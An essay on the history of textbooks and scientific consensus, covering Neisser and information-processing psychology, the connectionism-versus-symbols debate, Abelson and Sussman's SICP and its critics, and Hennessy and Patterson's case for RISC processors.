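The dispute extended beyond new research to material in Neisser's textbook, which several of the unsettled questions concerned. Two of the 59 phenomena were his own findings about how people search a display. But Newell also described himself as "half and half", and half of him was delighted with the progress of the previous decade. He saw no need to argue that people process information, because everyone at the symposium already worked on that assumption. These researchers therefore agreed on a general approach but not on how to settle a question with it.

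### Neisser's turn against information processing

By then Neisser had lost interest in the research his book had encouraged. He had wanted psychology to address important questions about human nature, and he found endless measurements of reaction times boring. At Cornell he had also come to know James Gibson, who argued that light reaching a moving observer already contains the information needed to perceive the surroundings. If so, the mind does not have to construct a picture of the world from fragments, as Neisser had said it did.

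Neisser went on sabbatical in 1973 intending to write a second edition. He wrote a chapter or two, gave up and began *Cognition and Reality* (1976) instead. There he tried to combine Gibson's view with his own in what he called the perceptual cycle. In this cycle, people's expectations direct where they look, and what they pick up changes the expectations that direct their next look. He also urged psychologists to study how people perceive and remember in ordinary life.

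James Cutting, a colleague at Cornell, remembers a "generally negative reception" that still stung in 1980. Neisser told Szokolszky that many people had liked the book and it had made some converts, but that this time he had said things nobody wanted to hear.

When Neisser published *Cognition and Reality* in 1976, he was far better known than in 1967 and wrote just as well, yet he could not move the field in a direction it was not already taking. The comparison with *Cognitive Psychology* is imperfect, because the later book was a speculative argument and not a survey for students, but it suggests that the first book's success depended heavily on what its readers already believed.

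In a paper based on a 1975 address, Neisser called information processing the "most popular current view" of perception before arguing against it. He had reason to play down its popularity, so his description is good evidence that the approach was widely accepted.

### A textbook that announced normal science, 1979

In *Cognitive Psychology and Information Processing*, Lachman, Lachman and Butterfield (1979) told students that cognitive psychology had a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Their opening chapter is called "Science and Paradigms: The Premises of This Book". Later chapters cover what psychology and other disciplines contributed to the information-processing paradigm, and reaction time as "the measure of an emerging paradigm". In the epilogue, they wrote that information-processing psychology had entered a stage of normal science.

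They did tell students about the critics, including Newell and Neisser, but suggested that such complaints might be inevitable as normal science matured in a new paradigm. As a field matures, they argued, researchers respond more to a growing technical literature, and their work can start to look narrow or irrelevant.

That may be true of some fields, but it makes the claim of maturity very hard to refute, because both agreement and complaints of fragmented research then count as evidence of a paradigm. Newell's complaint fits especially badly. Normal science is supposed to solve its puzzles, and he had said that psychologists grew tired of theirs without solving them. Kuhn also expected textbooks to pass on a paradigm through solved problems, as physics textbooks do without a first chapter telling students that physics has one.

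### Leahey's case against a cognitive revolution

The textbook's story needed a revolution, in which cognitive psychology had overthrown behaviourism. Leahey (1992), in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology*, argued that there had not been one. He drew five questions from Kuhn and two historians of science, and answered no to all of them:

| Question | Leahey's reason for answering no |
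|---|---|
| Did an old paradigm rule? | Behaviourists disagreed about basics, such as the place of consciousness |
| Did unexplained results cause a crisis? | Unease was vague, and the main pressure came from outside psychology |
| Was there a short struggle and a clear break? | The supposed revolution lasted from 1948 to at least 1971 |
| Was it international? | England had almost no behaviourists to overthrow |
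| Did a new paradigm take over? | Research teams had their own experimental models, and their shared beliefs were vague |

Leahey concluded that psychologists remembered a revolution anyway because Kuhn's book had worked as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Hardly anyone spoke of a revolution before the mid-1960s, by which time the book was in print. James Jenkins, who ran a research centre at the University of Minnesota, recalled that everybody there "toted around their little copy" of it. In Leahey's account, Lachman and colleagues then enshrined information processing as the new paradigm.

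Baars (1986), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology*, thought instead that a "quiet revolution" took place between 1955 and 1965, as psychologists gradually allowed themselves to infer things they could not observe, such as attention and meaning. They did this one experiment at a time, often using modest words like "memory" where they might have said "mental representation", and understood the size of the change only later. Leahey counted a change as a revolution only if participants noticed it while it was happening, so the two disagreed partly about what "revolution" means.

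The last question in the table matters most for judging the 1979 textbook, and its answer doesn't depend on how anyone defines a revolution. Leahey pointed out that the beliefs cognitive psychologists shared were general enough to fit Edward Tolman, a leading behaviourist of the 1930s. But even Leahey accepted that information processing was the mainstream of experimental psychology by 1992.

### When cognitive work overtook behaviourist work

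Several researchers have tried to measure whether cognitive psychology was dominant by 1979. In *Changes in Modern Psychology*, Friman and colleagues (1993) tracked citations to leading journals in cognitive psychology, behavioural psychology and psychoanalysis from 1979 to 1988. Citations to the cognitive journals rose, but those to the behavioural journals stayed high and did not decline. Friman and colleagues concluded that the figures did not support the idea that one school had displaced another.

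Robins, Gosling and Craik (1999), in *An empirical analysis of trends in psychology*, used three measures and reached the opposite conclusion. They counted keywords in four general psychology journals, keywords in dissertations, and the general journals' citations of each school's own journals. According to *Psychological Science at the Crossroads* (American Scientist, 1998), which summarises the work, cognitive psychology led in keywords from about 1971 and in citations from about 1979.

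The two findings can be reconciled. Three of the four behavioural journals that Friman and colleagues used were about therapy or applied work, where behaviourism was doing well. Robins and colleagues studied which research received attention in the general journals, where attention was shifting to cognitive research.

The early date of 1971 may also partly reflect the spread of the name "cognitive psychology". Robins and colleagues identified cognitive work by words beginning with "cognit", and behavioural work by "conditioning" and words beginning with "reinforc". Braat, Engelen and colleagues (2020) object in *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism* that nobody knows how many articles containing such words belong to the matching school. The problem is worse after 1967, because a psychologist who adopted Neisser's name for unchanged research would have started to count as cognitive.

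The clusters that Engelen and colleagues found do not depend on keywords. The ranges below are shares of all citations in networks of different sizes, from about 200 authors to about 13,000:

| Period | Behaviourist clusters | Cognitive clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–65 | 20–38% | 13–18% |
| 1966–70 | 20–23% | 13–28% |
| 1971–75 | 19–25% | 16–26% |
| 1976–80 | 11–21% | 21–26% |
| 1986–90 | 5–9% | 23–33% |

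Among the 200 or so most-cited authors, cognitive psychologists were ahead by 1966–70, with 28 percent of citations against 21. In the largest network, they were still behind in 1971–75, with 16 percent against 25, and took the lead in the next five years. Leading researchers turned to cognitive psychology about a decade before psychologists in general did.

Lachman and colleagues were therefore right that cognitive psychology had overtaken behaviourism by 1979, but only narrowly, and with about a quarter of the citations in psychology as a whole. These figures cannot support their claim about normal science, because psychologists can cite the same people and still have no way to settle their disagreements. A textbook's claim that its field is mature needs testing, and testing this one would mean checking whether psychologists had begun to answer questions like the ones on Newell's list.

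Dawson finds that recent textbooks present topics and methods but leave out the theoretical assumptions, so his third-year students cannot explain why a computer might be a good model of the mind. He blames complacency, because cognitive psychology has had no serious rival since it defeated behaviourism. That is a fair criticism of the teaching, but a field probably agrees more when its textbook authors feel no need to defend their assumptions than when they open with a chapter on their paradigm.

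## Competing textbooks in 1980s cognitive science

The paradigm that Lachman and colleagues announced to psychology students in 1979 was based on comparing the mind to a computer. Within ten years, researchers in cognitive science, the wider field that joins psychology to artificial intelligence, linguistics, philosophy and neuroscience, were arguing about whether the comparison was right. Students encountered the argument through rival textbooks, written for the same readers by people who disagreed about what an explanation in the field looks like. The biologists Watson and Hayes wrote very different textbooks, but either would have accepted Meselson and Stahl's experiment as evidence of how DNA copies itself. In cognitive science, one author could teach as an explanation what another considered only a rough description.

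### Rules or connections

On the older view, thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules. A symbol stands for something and combines with other symbols into longer expressions, as words do in a sentence. To explain how someone solves a problem, a psychologist works out the expressions in that person's mind and the rules that turn one into the next. Zenon Pylyshyn defended this view in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Allen Newell followed the advice he had given in 1972 and used a single program, Soar, to model many different tasks.

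The other view, connectionism, treats thinking as the activity of many simple units in a network. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it through connections of different strengths, and the total determines whether it turns on. The network learns by changing these strengths, and none of its parts needs to contain a rule. David Rumelhart and James McClelland compared this to a honeycomb, where balls of wax pressing against each other form a regular pattern that a rule can describe, though the wax contains no rule.

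Rumelhart, McClelland and the PDP Research Group presented connectionism in the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), which combined research reports with long tutorials. Until then, most researchers seem to have assumed that thinking consists of processing symbols. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), called the idea that intelligence comes from processing symbolic expressions the "central dogma" of cognitive science. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), thought researchers had largely settled the matter thirty years earlier, and noted with some irritation that people now called connectionism a Kuhnian paradigm shift. All four were defending symbols and had reason to exaggerate the earlier agreement, but calling connectionism a paradigm shift also implies that such agreement existed. The PDP volumes therefore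 challenged a view that many teachers had treated as settled.

### Teaching with software and a small network

Connectionists taught largely by having students run networks. McClelland began teaching a course on them at Carnegie Mellon in about 1986, and his students prompted a handbook, *Explorations in parallel distributed processing* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1988). It included seven simulation programs and the files needed for the exercises, so students could build a working model before deciding whether the mind worked that way.

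The best-known connectionist model learned the past tense of English verbs. Training it took 260 hours of computer time, too long for a class exercise. But Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) first explains the principle with a network small enough to check by hand.

This network has eight input units and eight output units. Each input pattern turns on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. For seventeen of the eighteen possible patterns, the correct output keeps the first two numbers and changes 7 to 8 or 8 to 7. The exception, 1-4-7, stays the same, much as "hit" does in the past tense.

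Suppose that output unit 8 has a connection of +4 from input 7, −3 from input 1, −3 from input 4 and 0 from input 5, and that it turns on when its total is above zero. Then

total for 1-5-7 = −3 + 0 + 4 = +1

total for 1-4-7 = −3 − 3 + 4 = −2.

The unit turns on for the regular pattern and stays off for the exception. These strengths are invented, but Rumelhart and McClelland's network learned a similar arrangement through training. Whenever an output unit was wrongly off, the program slightly strengthened its connections from the active inputs and lowered its threshold. Whenever a unit was wrongly on, the program did the reverse.

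The network first learned the exception easily, alongside only one other pattern. When the regular patterns were added, it began to get the exception wrong, and after 40 passes it still got it wrong more than half the time. After 500 passes it was nearly always right.

### The past-tense model

Children go through a similar sequence. They first use a few common past tenses correctly, such as "came" and "went". Later they say "comed" or "goed", and can add "-ed" to verbs an experimenter has invented. Eventually they recover the irregular forms. Many psychologists took the errors as evidence that children had learned a rule.

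Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce the sequence without one. Their network had 460 input units for the sounds of the verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, with a connection from every input to every output, or 211,600 in all. Each unit stood for a combination of features of neighbouring sounds. The output units worked by chance, turning on with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(n − θ)/T)),

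where n is the unit's total input, θ is its threshold and T sets how random it is. If the total equals the threshold, p is one half. The randomness slowed learning, so the regular verbs went on interfering with the irregular ones for longer.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 passes. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell as soon as the new verbs were added. Until about the thirtieth pass, forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct ones, which then slowly recovered.

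To test what the network had learned, they stopped the training and gave it 86 new verbs. It got more than 90 percent of the sound features right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It had also learned some of the minor patterns among irregular verbs, producing "wept" as well as "weeped" and "clung" as well as "clinged".

### Two ways of marking the same test

Pinker and Prince examined the same results and concluded that the model had failed to learn the English past tense. The dispute is clearest in the 72 regular verbs among the 86. The network could produce several past tenses for one verb, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and Rumelhart and McClelland counted any form above 0.2 as a response.

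| Forms above 0.2 | Verbs | Rumelhart and McClelland | Pinker and Prince |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 | Success | Success |
| The correct form and a wrong one | 12 | Success | Failure |
| Only wrong forms | 6 | Failure | Failure |
| None | 6 | Left out | Failure |

Rumelhart and McClelland counted 60 successes out of 66, or 91 percent, and Pinker and Prince counted 48 out of 72, or 67 percent. Pinker and Prince considered 20 of the failures serious. The network produced "membled" as well as "mailed" for "mail", and only a form with two endings, roughly "typeded", for "type". It produced no clear past tense for "jump" or "soak".

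Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that children are unreliable too. In a 1958 experiment, young schoolchildren gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 percent of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate children, and that every adult knows the past tense of "soak". This is a fair objection to the network as a model of adults. Pinker and Prince blamed the network's design, because it had learned only responses to particular combinations of sounds, whereas a rule can add "-ed" to any verb, whatever its sounds.

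Pinker and Prince's objection to the account of children's errors was more damaging. Regular verbs made up 2 of the first 10 verbs the network was trained on (20 percent) and 336 of the full 420 (80 percent). The network began to make childlike errors exactly when the proportion jumped. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the jump by arguing that a child's vocabulary grows suddenly and that the rarer verbs are mostly regular. But when Pinker and Prince counted the verbs in records of children's speech, about half were regular at every stage, including when the errors began. So the network had reproduced the children's errors through a jump in the proportion of regular verbs that the children had not experienced.

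They also sketched a rule-based learner that would make some of the same errors, so the errors alone were not evidence for networks over rules. But they called their sketch "ridiculously simple" and conceded that no rule-based theory was as explicit as the model they were attacking. They admired the model's precision, which had made it possible to show where it went wrong.

The argument continued for decades. Pinker later proposed that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, set out the two theories' opposite predictions. If Pinker was right, for example, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule while sparing memory. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had "won", but they thought research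 on language had absorbed the model's main ideas, including its attention to statistical patterns.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn based their objection on a general feature of language and thought, not on how any one network performed. They observed that people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a huge phrase book might know only one of these sentences, but a native speaker would understand both. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that thought has it too, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

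They explained it by supposing that the two thoughts are built from the same parts in a different order. If so, thoughts have an internal structure like that of sentences, as the symbolic view holds. A network might instead represent the first thought by turning on three units, for "John as lover", "loves" and "the girl as loved". The second thought would need units for "the girl as lover" and "John as loved". A network could have the first set of units without the second, so it does not explain why people always have both abilities.

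A connectionist could build a network that does combine parts in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this and argued that such a network would only show how the brain carries out symbolic processing, and that psychologists would still explain thinking in terms of symbols. In the dilemma as *Systematicity redux* states it, a connectionist theory either fails to explain systematicity or is no alternative to the symbolic one.

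Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main disagreement. Others designed networks to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reported that quite a number of these networks existed, but that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Twenty years later, MIT Press published a volume on the question, *The architecture of cognition rethinking Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge* (2014).

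The systematicity argument is a good reason to want an account of how thoughts share parts, but it proves less than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. A programmer could also write symbolic rules that accept "John loves the girl" and reject "The girl loves John". Symbols make systematicity easy to explain but don't guarantee it, so connectionists can reasonably ask that their models not have to guarantee it either. The later success of neural networks in computing doesn't settle how people think.

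### How the introductions handled the split

Anyone writing a general introduction had to decide how to present an unresolved dispute. Neil Stillings and his colleagues published theirs in 1987, a year after the PDP volumes. The second edition, *Cognitive science* (Stillings, 1995), covers connectionism in the last section of the chapter on the architecture of the mind, after propositions, schemas and working memory, and in one section of the chapter on language processing. Section titles are only a rough guide to emphasis, but Stillings and his colleagues had had eight years to rearrange the book and still taught the symbolic account first, with connectionism as an addition to it.

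Philip Johnson-Laird's *The Computer and the Mind* (1988) largely avoided taking sides. Johnson-Laird wrote that cognitive science tries to explain the mind's workings "by treating them as computations". Supporters of either side could accept this, because networks also compute. He introduced networks in the tenth chapter and ended by defending the computational view against critics of the whole field.

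*Foundations of cognitive science* (Posner, 1989) gave the two sides separate chapters. Pylyshyn wrote on computing, Newell and two colleagues on symbolic architectures, and Rumelhart on "a connectionist approach". The 888-page collection is closer to a handbook than a textbook, and its 21 chapters did not have to agree. Pinker, who represented one side of the past-tense debate, wrote the chapter on how children acquire language, so readers learned about that debate from his side.

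Separate chapters have remained a common solution. Bermúdez's *Cognitive Science*, a current textbook, has one chapter on symbol systems and another on neural networks, then covers dynamical systems and Bayesian models. All four approaches come after a chapter called "The Discipline Matures", under the heading "Models and Tools", which presents them more as options for a researcher than as rival accounts of the mind.

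### Whether the disciplines ever merged

Thirty years after these introductions, *What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the disciplines had become one science, using two measures based on publications and two based on institutions. In more than a thousand articles from the journal *Cognitive Science*, psychology dominated both the authors' affiliations and the citations. Degree programmes showed "a striking lack of curricular consensus". Núñez and colleagues concluded that the field had never become a mature, coherent discipline and had largely been absorbed by psychology.

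Psychology's dominance is weaker evidence than the variety of degree programmes, because psychology is a large discipline and might dominate any journal it shared with linguistics and philosophy. The variety of programmes also bears more directly on textbooks. Computer science departments, by contrast, mostly shared a core of courses by 1971.

Several researchers rejected the verdict. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, argued that the criteria did not suit the field, which they thought was thriving in research and education. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, considered it premature to declare the field's end and held that the field need not resemble physics. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, defended the field's variety. *Missing the Forest for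 the Trees* allows that the account may be accurate but holds that the field is alive and took a path its founders did not expect. These defenders had good reason to cite a shared core if they could, but they mostly argued that the field can do without one.

The introductions of 1987 to 1989 show that teachers wanted a course called cognitive science and that publishers expected to sell books for it. The name was already established, since the journal *Cognitive Science* had begun in 1977:

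lag on the name = 1987 − 1977 = +10 years.

Cognitive scientists have no date of agreement on methods, so the gap between textbooks and consensus cannot be calculated. More textbooks would not have established a date, because each author could give symbols and networks as much space as they liked and still be introducing the same subject. A problem that teachers on both sides set their students and marked in the same way would be better evidence of a shared core. Past-tense verbs came close, since both sides accepted them as a test, but they disagreed about the results.

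## Arguing for one side in programming and computer architecture

Most introductions to cognitive science covered both symbols and networks, whereas a partisan textbook teaches one answer to a question that divides experts. It may describe the other side fairly, but its exercises train students in only one way of working. Such a book can't codify a consensus on the disputed question, though if experts later agree, it may have helped bring that about.

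Two famous computing textbooks took sides. *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* (1985), by Harold Abelson and Gerald Sussman with Julie Sussman, rests on a view of what it means to think well about programs. *Computer Architecture: A Quantitative Approach* (1990), by John Hennessy and David Patterson, rests on measurements of how fast computers run. Critics could check Hennessy and Patterson's claims by timing a machine, but they had no comparable test for Abelson and Sussman's view.

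### Programs for people to read

Abelson and Sussman's book shares its title with MIT's introductory programming course, 6.001. They write in the *Preface to the First Edition* that they had worked on the course since 1978 and had taught it in its current form since 1980, to between 600 and 700 students a year. Every electrical engineering or computer science major had to take it.

Abelson and Sussman saw a programming language mainly as a medium for expressing ideas, and wanted programs written "for people to read, and only incidentally for machines to execute". Large programs are difficult because nobody can keep all the details in mind. Their course therefore taught ways of controlling complexity, such as hiding the details of a part behind a name so that other programmers can use it without knowing how it works. They thought it less essential for beginners to learn the syntax of particular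 languages, clever algorithms, or even the mathematical analysis of algorithms that Knuth had done much to establish.

Most introductory programming courses went through the features of a popular language and relied heavily on assignment, the operation that changes the value stored under a name. Abelson and Sussman instead used Scheme, a small dialect of Lisp, and did not introduce assignment until about halfway through their book.

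They had a good reason to wait, which the online edition from Source Academy explains with two short programs. In the first half of the book, students can work out what a program does by substitution, replacing each name with its value and simplifying, as in school algebra. Let D be a function that subtracts an amount from a fixed balance of 25. Then

D(20) = 25 − 20 = 5,

and the answer is 5 every time.

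Now let W be a function that keeps a balance, also starting at 25. When someone withdraws an amount, W subtracts it from the balance, stores the result as the new balance and reports it. If a student substitutes 25 for the balance as before, W(20) becomes

set the balance to 25 − 20, then report 25.

The correct answer is 5, because W changes the balance before returning it. A second W(20) gives −15. The word "balance" now stands for a place that holds a value rather than the value itself, so nobody can predict what W will return without knowing what happened earlier.

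Abelson and Sussman went on to teach assignment because it is a natural way to model things that change, such as bank accounts. But by then their students had a reason to see it as a disadvantage. For example, if Peter and Paul share an account that has two names in the program, a programmer looking for whatever changed Paul's balance also has to check every use of Peter's name for the account.

### Wadler's objections to Scheme

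Philip Wadler, who had two years' experience of courses at Oxford, agreed with Abelson and Sussman about the purpose of a first course but objected to Scheme. In *A critique of Abelson and Sussman* (Wadler, 1987), he argued that students would learn the same principles better in a language such as Miranda. Miranda programs look more like ordinary mathematics and define a function case by case. The computer checks that each function receives the right type of data, and it calculates a value only when it is needed (lazy evaluation).

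One of the book's exercises asks for the total weight of a mobile with two branches, each holding either a weight or another mobile. Wadler found that beginners had trouble because the question barely addresses the simplest case, a single weight. In Miranda, they would first declare that a structure is either a weight or a mobile with two branches, which would make the simplest case explicit.

His most serious objection was that Scheme breaks some useful mathematical laws. Suppose one list holds the numbers from 7 to 42, another holds the numbers from −42 to −7, and a program must return the first square root from the combined lists. The answer should be the same whether the program joins the lists and then takes square roots, or takes the roots and then joins the results. With the delayed lists in Abelson and Sussman's book, joining first gives √7, or about 2.65, but taking roots first produces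 an error because Scheme computes the square root of −42 before joining the lists. Under lazy evaluation, both methods give √7 because neither computes the square root of −42.

Abelson and Sussman knew about this problem. They had rejected lazy evaluation because it would make assignment impossibly difficult to use. Wadler took their side of the argument further and would have left assignment out of the first course altogether. He also had a stake in the argument, since he and Richard Bird published a textbook on this style of programming in 1988.

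Matthias Felleisen, another critic of the book, was not impressed by Wadler's knowledge of Scheme. He wrote in *Papers on criticism of Scheme* (Felleisen, 2008) that Wadler knew the language "the way I know Fortran iv". But he granted that Wadler had a good point about using simple subsets of Scheme in teaching.

### A book of examples without a method

In *The structure and interpretation of the computer science curriculum*, Felleisen, Findler and colleagues (2004) credit Abelson and Sussman with revolutionising introductory courses. Many universities quickly switched to the pair's textbook, which sold 45,000 copies in its first five years. Its use fell just as quickly in the early 1990s. Some teachers complained that it was too difficult for students outside MIT, and others that programming in Scheme was too unlike programming in other languages.

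Felleisen and colleagues thought the book's main fault was that it never explains how to design a program. For instance, it shows that layers of abstraction are useful, but not how to recognize when a problem needs one. Students read finished programs, then modify them or write similar ones. Kuhn thought people learn a science in roughly this way, by working through exemplars, but Felleisen and colleagues considered this method barely better than that of an ordinary programming textbook.

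The examples also required a lot of outside knowledge, such as symbolic differentiation and digital circuits. That suited engineering students at MIT, but students elsewhere could spend most of their effort on the mathematics and decide that programming itself was shallow.

Their own textbook, *How to Design Programs*, gives students a recipe in which they describe the data, state the function's purpose, write down examples, lay out the function to match the data, write the code, and turn the examples into tests. The first step is much like Wadler's remedy for the mobile exercise, but in Scheme.

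At Northeastern University, students who had taken the *How to Design Programs* course were five times as likely to earn an A in the next course as students who had learned C++. The comparison covered only about 150 students, and the two groups came from different departments. Because the other group had learned C++, the result is better evidence for *How to Design Programs* than against Abelson and Sussman.

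### Why MIT replaced the course

MIT first offered a replacement in 2006, built around robots and Python, with Abelson as one of its teachers. The old course continued alongside it for a while. A reader commenting on *MIT replaces Scheme with Python* (2009) believed the old course had last run in spring 2008.

Sussman gave his explanation at the International Lisp Conference in March 2009, and two people in the audience wrote it down. According to wingolog's *international lisp conference* (2009), he said that engineers in 1980 built systems from small parts that they understood completely. An engineer can read a resistor's resistance from its coloured bands and use Ohm's law to predict how it will behave. The course taught students to combine parts like these. Programmers now use large, often poorly documented libraries written by people they have never met, and have to "do basic science"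 on them by trying different inputs and watching what happens. Robots are good practice for this because their wheels slip and their surroundings change.

Sussman thought MIT had probably chosen Python just because it had a library for controlling the robot. The other listener, who published *Why MIT now uses python instead of scheme for its undergraduate CS* (2009) with Sussman's permission, asked whether the ideas in the book now mattered less. Sussman answered with an emphatic "no", but added that Python made students productive sooner.

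Both reports are from memory, and Sussman was explaining a committee's decision. A teaching assistant on the first version of the new course has objected that his remarks do not really explain the decision, and began instead with how the department organised its introductory courses in the 1980s. The *Preface to the First Edition* also complicates Sussman's contrast between the two periods, because it already says that students should know "what they need not understand at any moment". A programmer who uses a stranger's library relies on the same skill, but Abelson and Sussman's students could usually trust the description of a part, or open it up and check.

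The retirement did not refute the book's claims about programs. Assignment still breaks substitution, and nobody has shown that controlling complexity is unimportant. The work that most programmers do had changed, and so had the best way to start learning it. The book's decline at other universities in the early 1990s is stronger evidence against it, because it came earlier and followed complaints from people who had taught with it. Even so, the decline is evidence that the book suited too few students, and the book could still be right about programs.

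MIT Press published a JavaScript edition of *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* in 2022. Source Academy still lists sections on the benefits and costs of introducing assignment, and the bank balance goes wrong in the same way as in the Scheme version, so the argument never depended on Scheme. JavaScript has the more familiar mathematical notation Wadler wanted, but not the lazy evaluation or type checker.

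There is no lag to calculate between Abelson and Sussman's book and a consensus on methods, because teachers still disagree about what a first programming course should be. Many departments adopted the book's approach and then gave it up.

### The dispute over simple and complex instructions

Hennessy and Patterson joined a dispute about hardware. A processor's instruction set is the list of instructions it can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. During the 1970s, architects kept adding more elaborate instructions. Many of these ran on microcode, a hidden program inside the processor that breaks each instruction into simpler steps.

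Architects had sensible reasons for this. Memory had been slow and expensive, and powerful instructions made programs shorter. They also hoped to bring the machine's instructions closer to the languages people programmed in. But Patterson had spent part of 1979 at Digital Equipment Corporation working on microcode errors in its VAX computers, whose instruction set was very complicated, and came away doubting the whole approach.

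*The Case for the Reduced Instruction Set Computer* (Patterson and Ditzel, 1980) named the two sides. A reduced instruction set computer (RISC) has a few simple instructions, while a complex instruction set computer (CISC) has many elaborate ones. Patterson and Ditzel argued that compilers hardly used the elaborate instructions. In programs from one IBM compiler, 10 instructions made up 80 percent of the instructions executed, and 30 made up 99 percent.

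Elaborate instructions could even be slower than a series of simple ones. The VAX's INDEX instruction finds the address of an item in a table and checks that the item is within the table's limits. When Patterson and Ditzel replaced it with a comparison, a jump, an addition and a multiplication, the same job ran 45 percent faster. They also blamed complexity for long design times and for errors. Digital had already issued more than 50 corrections to the VAX's microcode.

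Patterson had sent a draft to friends at Digital, and two engineers there, Douglas Clark and William Strecker, wrote a reply that appeared alongside it. Patterson recalls in an essay for SIGARCH, ACM's computer architecture group, that the two papers started a "war" lasting several years. According to The Chip Letter's *RISC on a Chip*, Clark and Strecker's main objection was that no real hardware existed to support the claims. This was fair in 1980, though students at Berkeley were already working on a chip.

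Real chips did not immediately settle the debate over RISC. In *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (1985), Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues warned that articles on RISC could be misleading. They wanted designers to think about which functions belong in hardware and which in software, instead of being guided by labels that covered several changes. RISC designs typically had simple instructions and many registers, the small, fast stores inside a processor. A machine with complex instructions could also have extra registers, so a fast RISC chip did not prove that simple instructions had made it fast.

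### Three numbers that decide running time

Hennessy and Patterson's textbook compares processors with one equation:

time = instructions × cycles per instruction × cycle time.

A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. The equation is true by definition, so both sides can accept it, and it also shows what they disagreed about. Complex instructions reduce the number of instructions, since each does more work, but they usually increase the cycles per instruction and may increase the time per cycle. People will therefore favour CISC if they count only instructions and RISC if they look only at cycles per instruction.

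Dileep Bhandarkar of Digital and Clark, who had helped write the 1980 reply, published a careful comparison in 1991. They chose two machines with similar internal organisation, Digital's VAX 8700 and the M/2000 from MIPS, a company that Hennessy had co-founded, and ran nine standard test programs on each. On average the MIPS machine executed about 2.2 times as many instructions but needed far fewer cycles for each one. For a program that takes 10 million instructions on the VAX, their averages give roughly these times:

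| | VAX 8700 | MIPS M/2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10 million | 22 million |
| Cycles per instruction | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| Total cycles | 99 million | 37 million |
| Cycle time | 45 nanoseconds | 40 nanoseconds |
| Time | 4.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The machine with simple instructions needed fewer cycles to run each program, even though it executed more than twice as many instructions. Its advantage in cycles averaged about a factor of 2.7 and ranged from just under 2 to almost 4, depending on the program. Bhandarkar and Clark concluded that RISC, at least as MIPS had built it, gave a significant advantage in processor performance. This is strong evidence of agreement, since Clark had argued against RISC and Digital had sold the slower machine.

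Two machines cannot represent every design, and some of the gap may have come from better compilers. But a critic who suspected this now knew what to measure. Clark and Strecker had asked for evidence from hardware in 1980, and Clark helped provide it in 1991.

### A soft sell for RISC

By the time Hennessy and Patterson's textbook went on sale in May 1990, according to Morgan Kaufmann's *Book availability* (1990), the industry had largely decided in favour of RISC for new designs. The book includes a survey of four popular RISC architectures, and two of them came from Intel and Motorola, whose best-known processors had complex instruction sets. If we take the release of Intel's in 1989 as the date of agreement, then

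lag on results = 1990 − 1989 = +1 year,

which is too small to mean much. Hennessy and Patterson had taken sides in a dispute that was nearly over among designers, though most personal computers still ran on Intel's older, complex instruction set.

Hennessy and Patterson were hardly neutral about RISC. Hennessy was still chief scientist of MIPS, and Patterson's Berkeley design was the ancestor of Sun's SPARC processor. In *RISC Management*, published in Communications of the ACM, Hennessy says that in the early years they had lacked a good scientific explanation of why RISC worked, and that they wrote the book partly to explain the ideas "quantitatively and scientifically". To avoid favouring either of their own designs, they invented an instruction set for the book, called DLX, but it was also a RISC design.

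In *The Theory and Practice of Computer Design and Implementation*, a review for programmers, Duncan nevertheless found the book balanced. The book takes examples from the VAX, the IBM 360 and the Intel 8086 as well as DLX, and gives detailed figures on how often programs use these machines' instructions. Much of the data supports RISC, but Duncan called the book "strictly a soft sell" that leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.

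One of the book's exemplars works the same way. Amdahl's Law holds that the gain from making one part of a computer faster depends on how much of the time the computer uses that part. Suppose that a processor is busy half the time and waits for disks and other devices for the rest, and that it accounts for a third of the machine's cost. A new one is five times as fast and costs five times as much. Then

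speedup = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 1.67

new cost = 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 2.33 times the old cost.

The machine's cost rises by more than its speed, so the new processor is a poor buy. Nothing in this calculation favours RISC, and a VAX designer could have used it. But a student who applies it to the IBM figures will see the problem with rare instructions. If those outside the most common 30 take up 1 percent of the running time, even making them instantaneous speeds up the program by only about

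1/0.99 = 1.01 times.

Rare instructions may take longer than average, which would make the gain larger, so the student would need to time them as well as count them. Students can therefore come to prefer simple instructions without the book telling them to.

The book also reached working computer designers. Hennessy estimates that in its first year it sold about as many copies to engineers as to academics, which is unusual for a textbook. Dave Cutler, who led a design team at Microsoft, bought a copy for everyone on it. The foreword to the fifth edition is by an engineer who began graduate school when the first edition appeared and learned the field with the book "as a compass".

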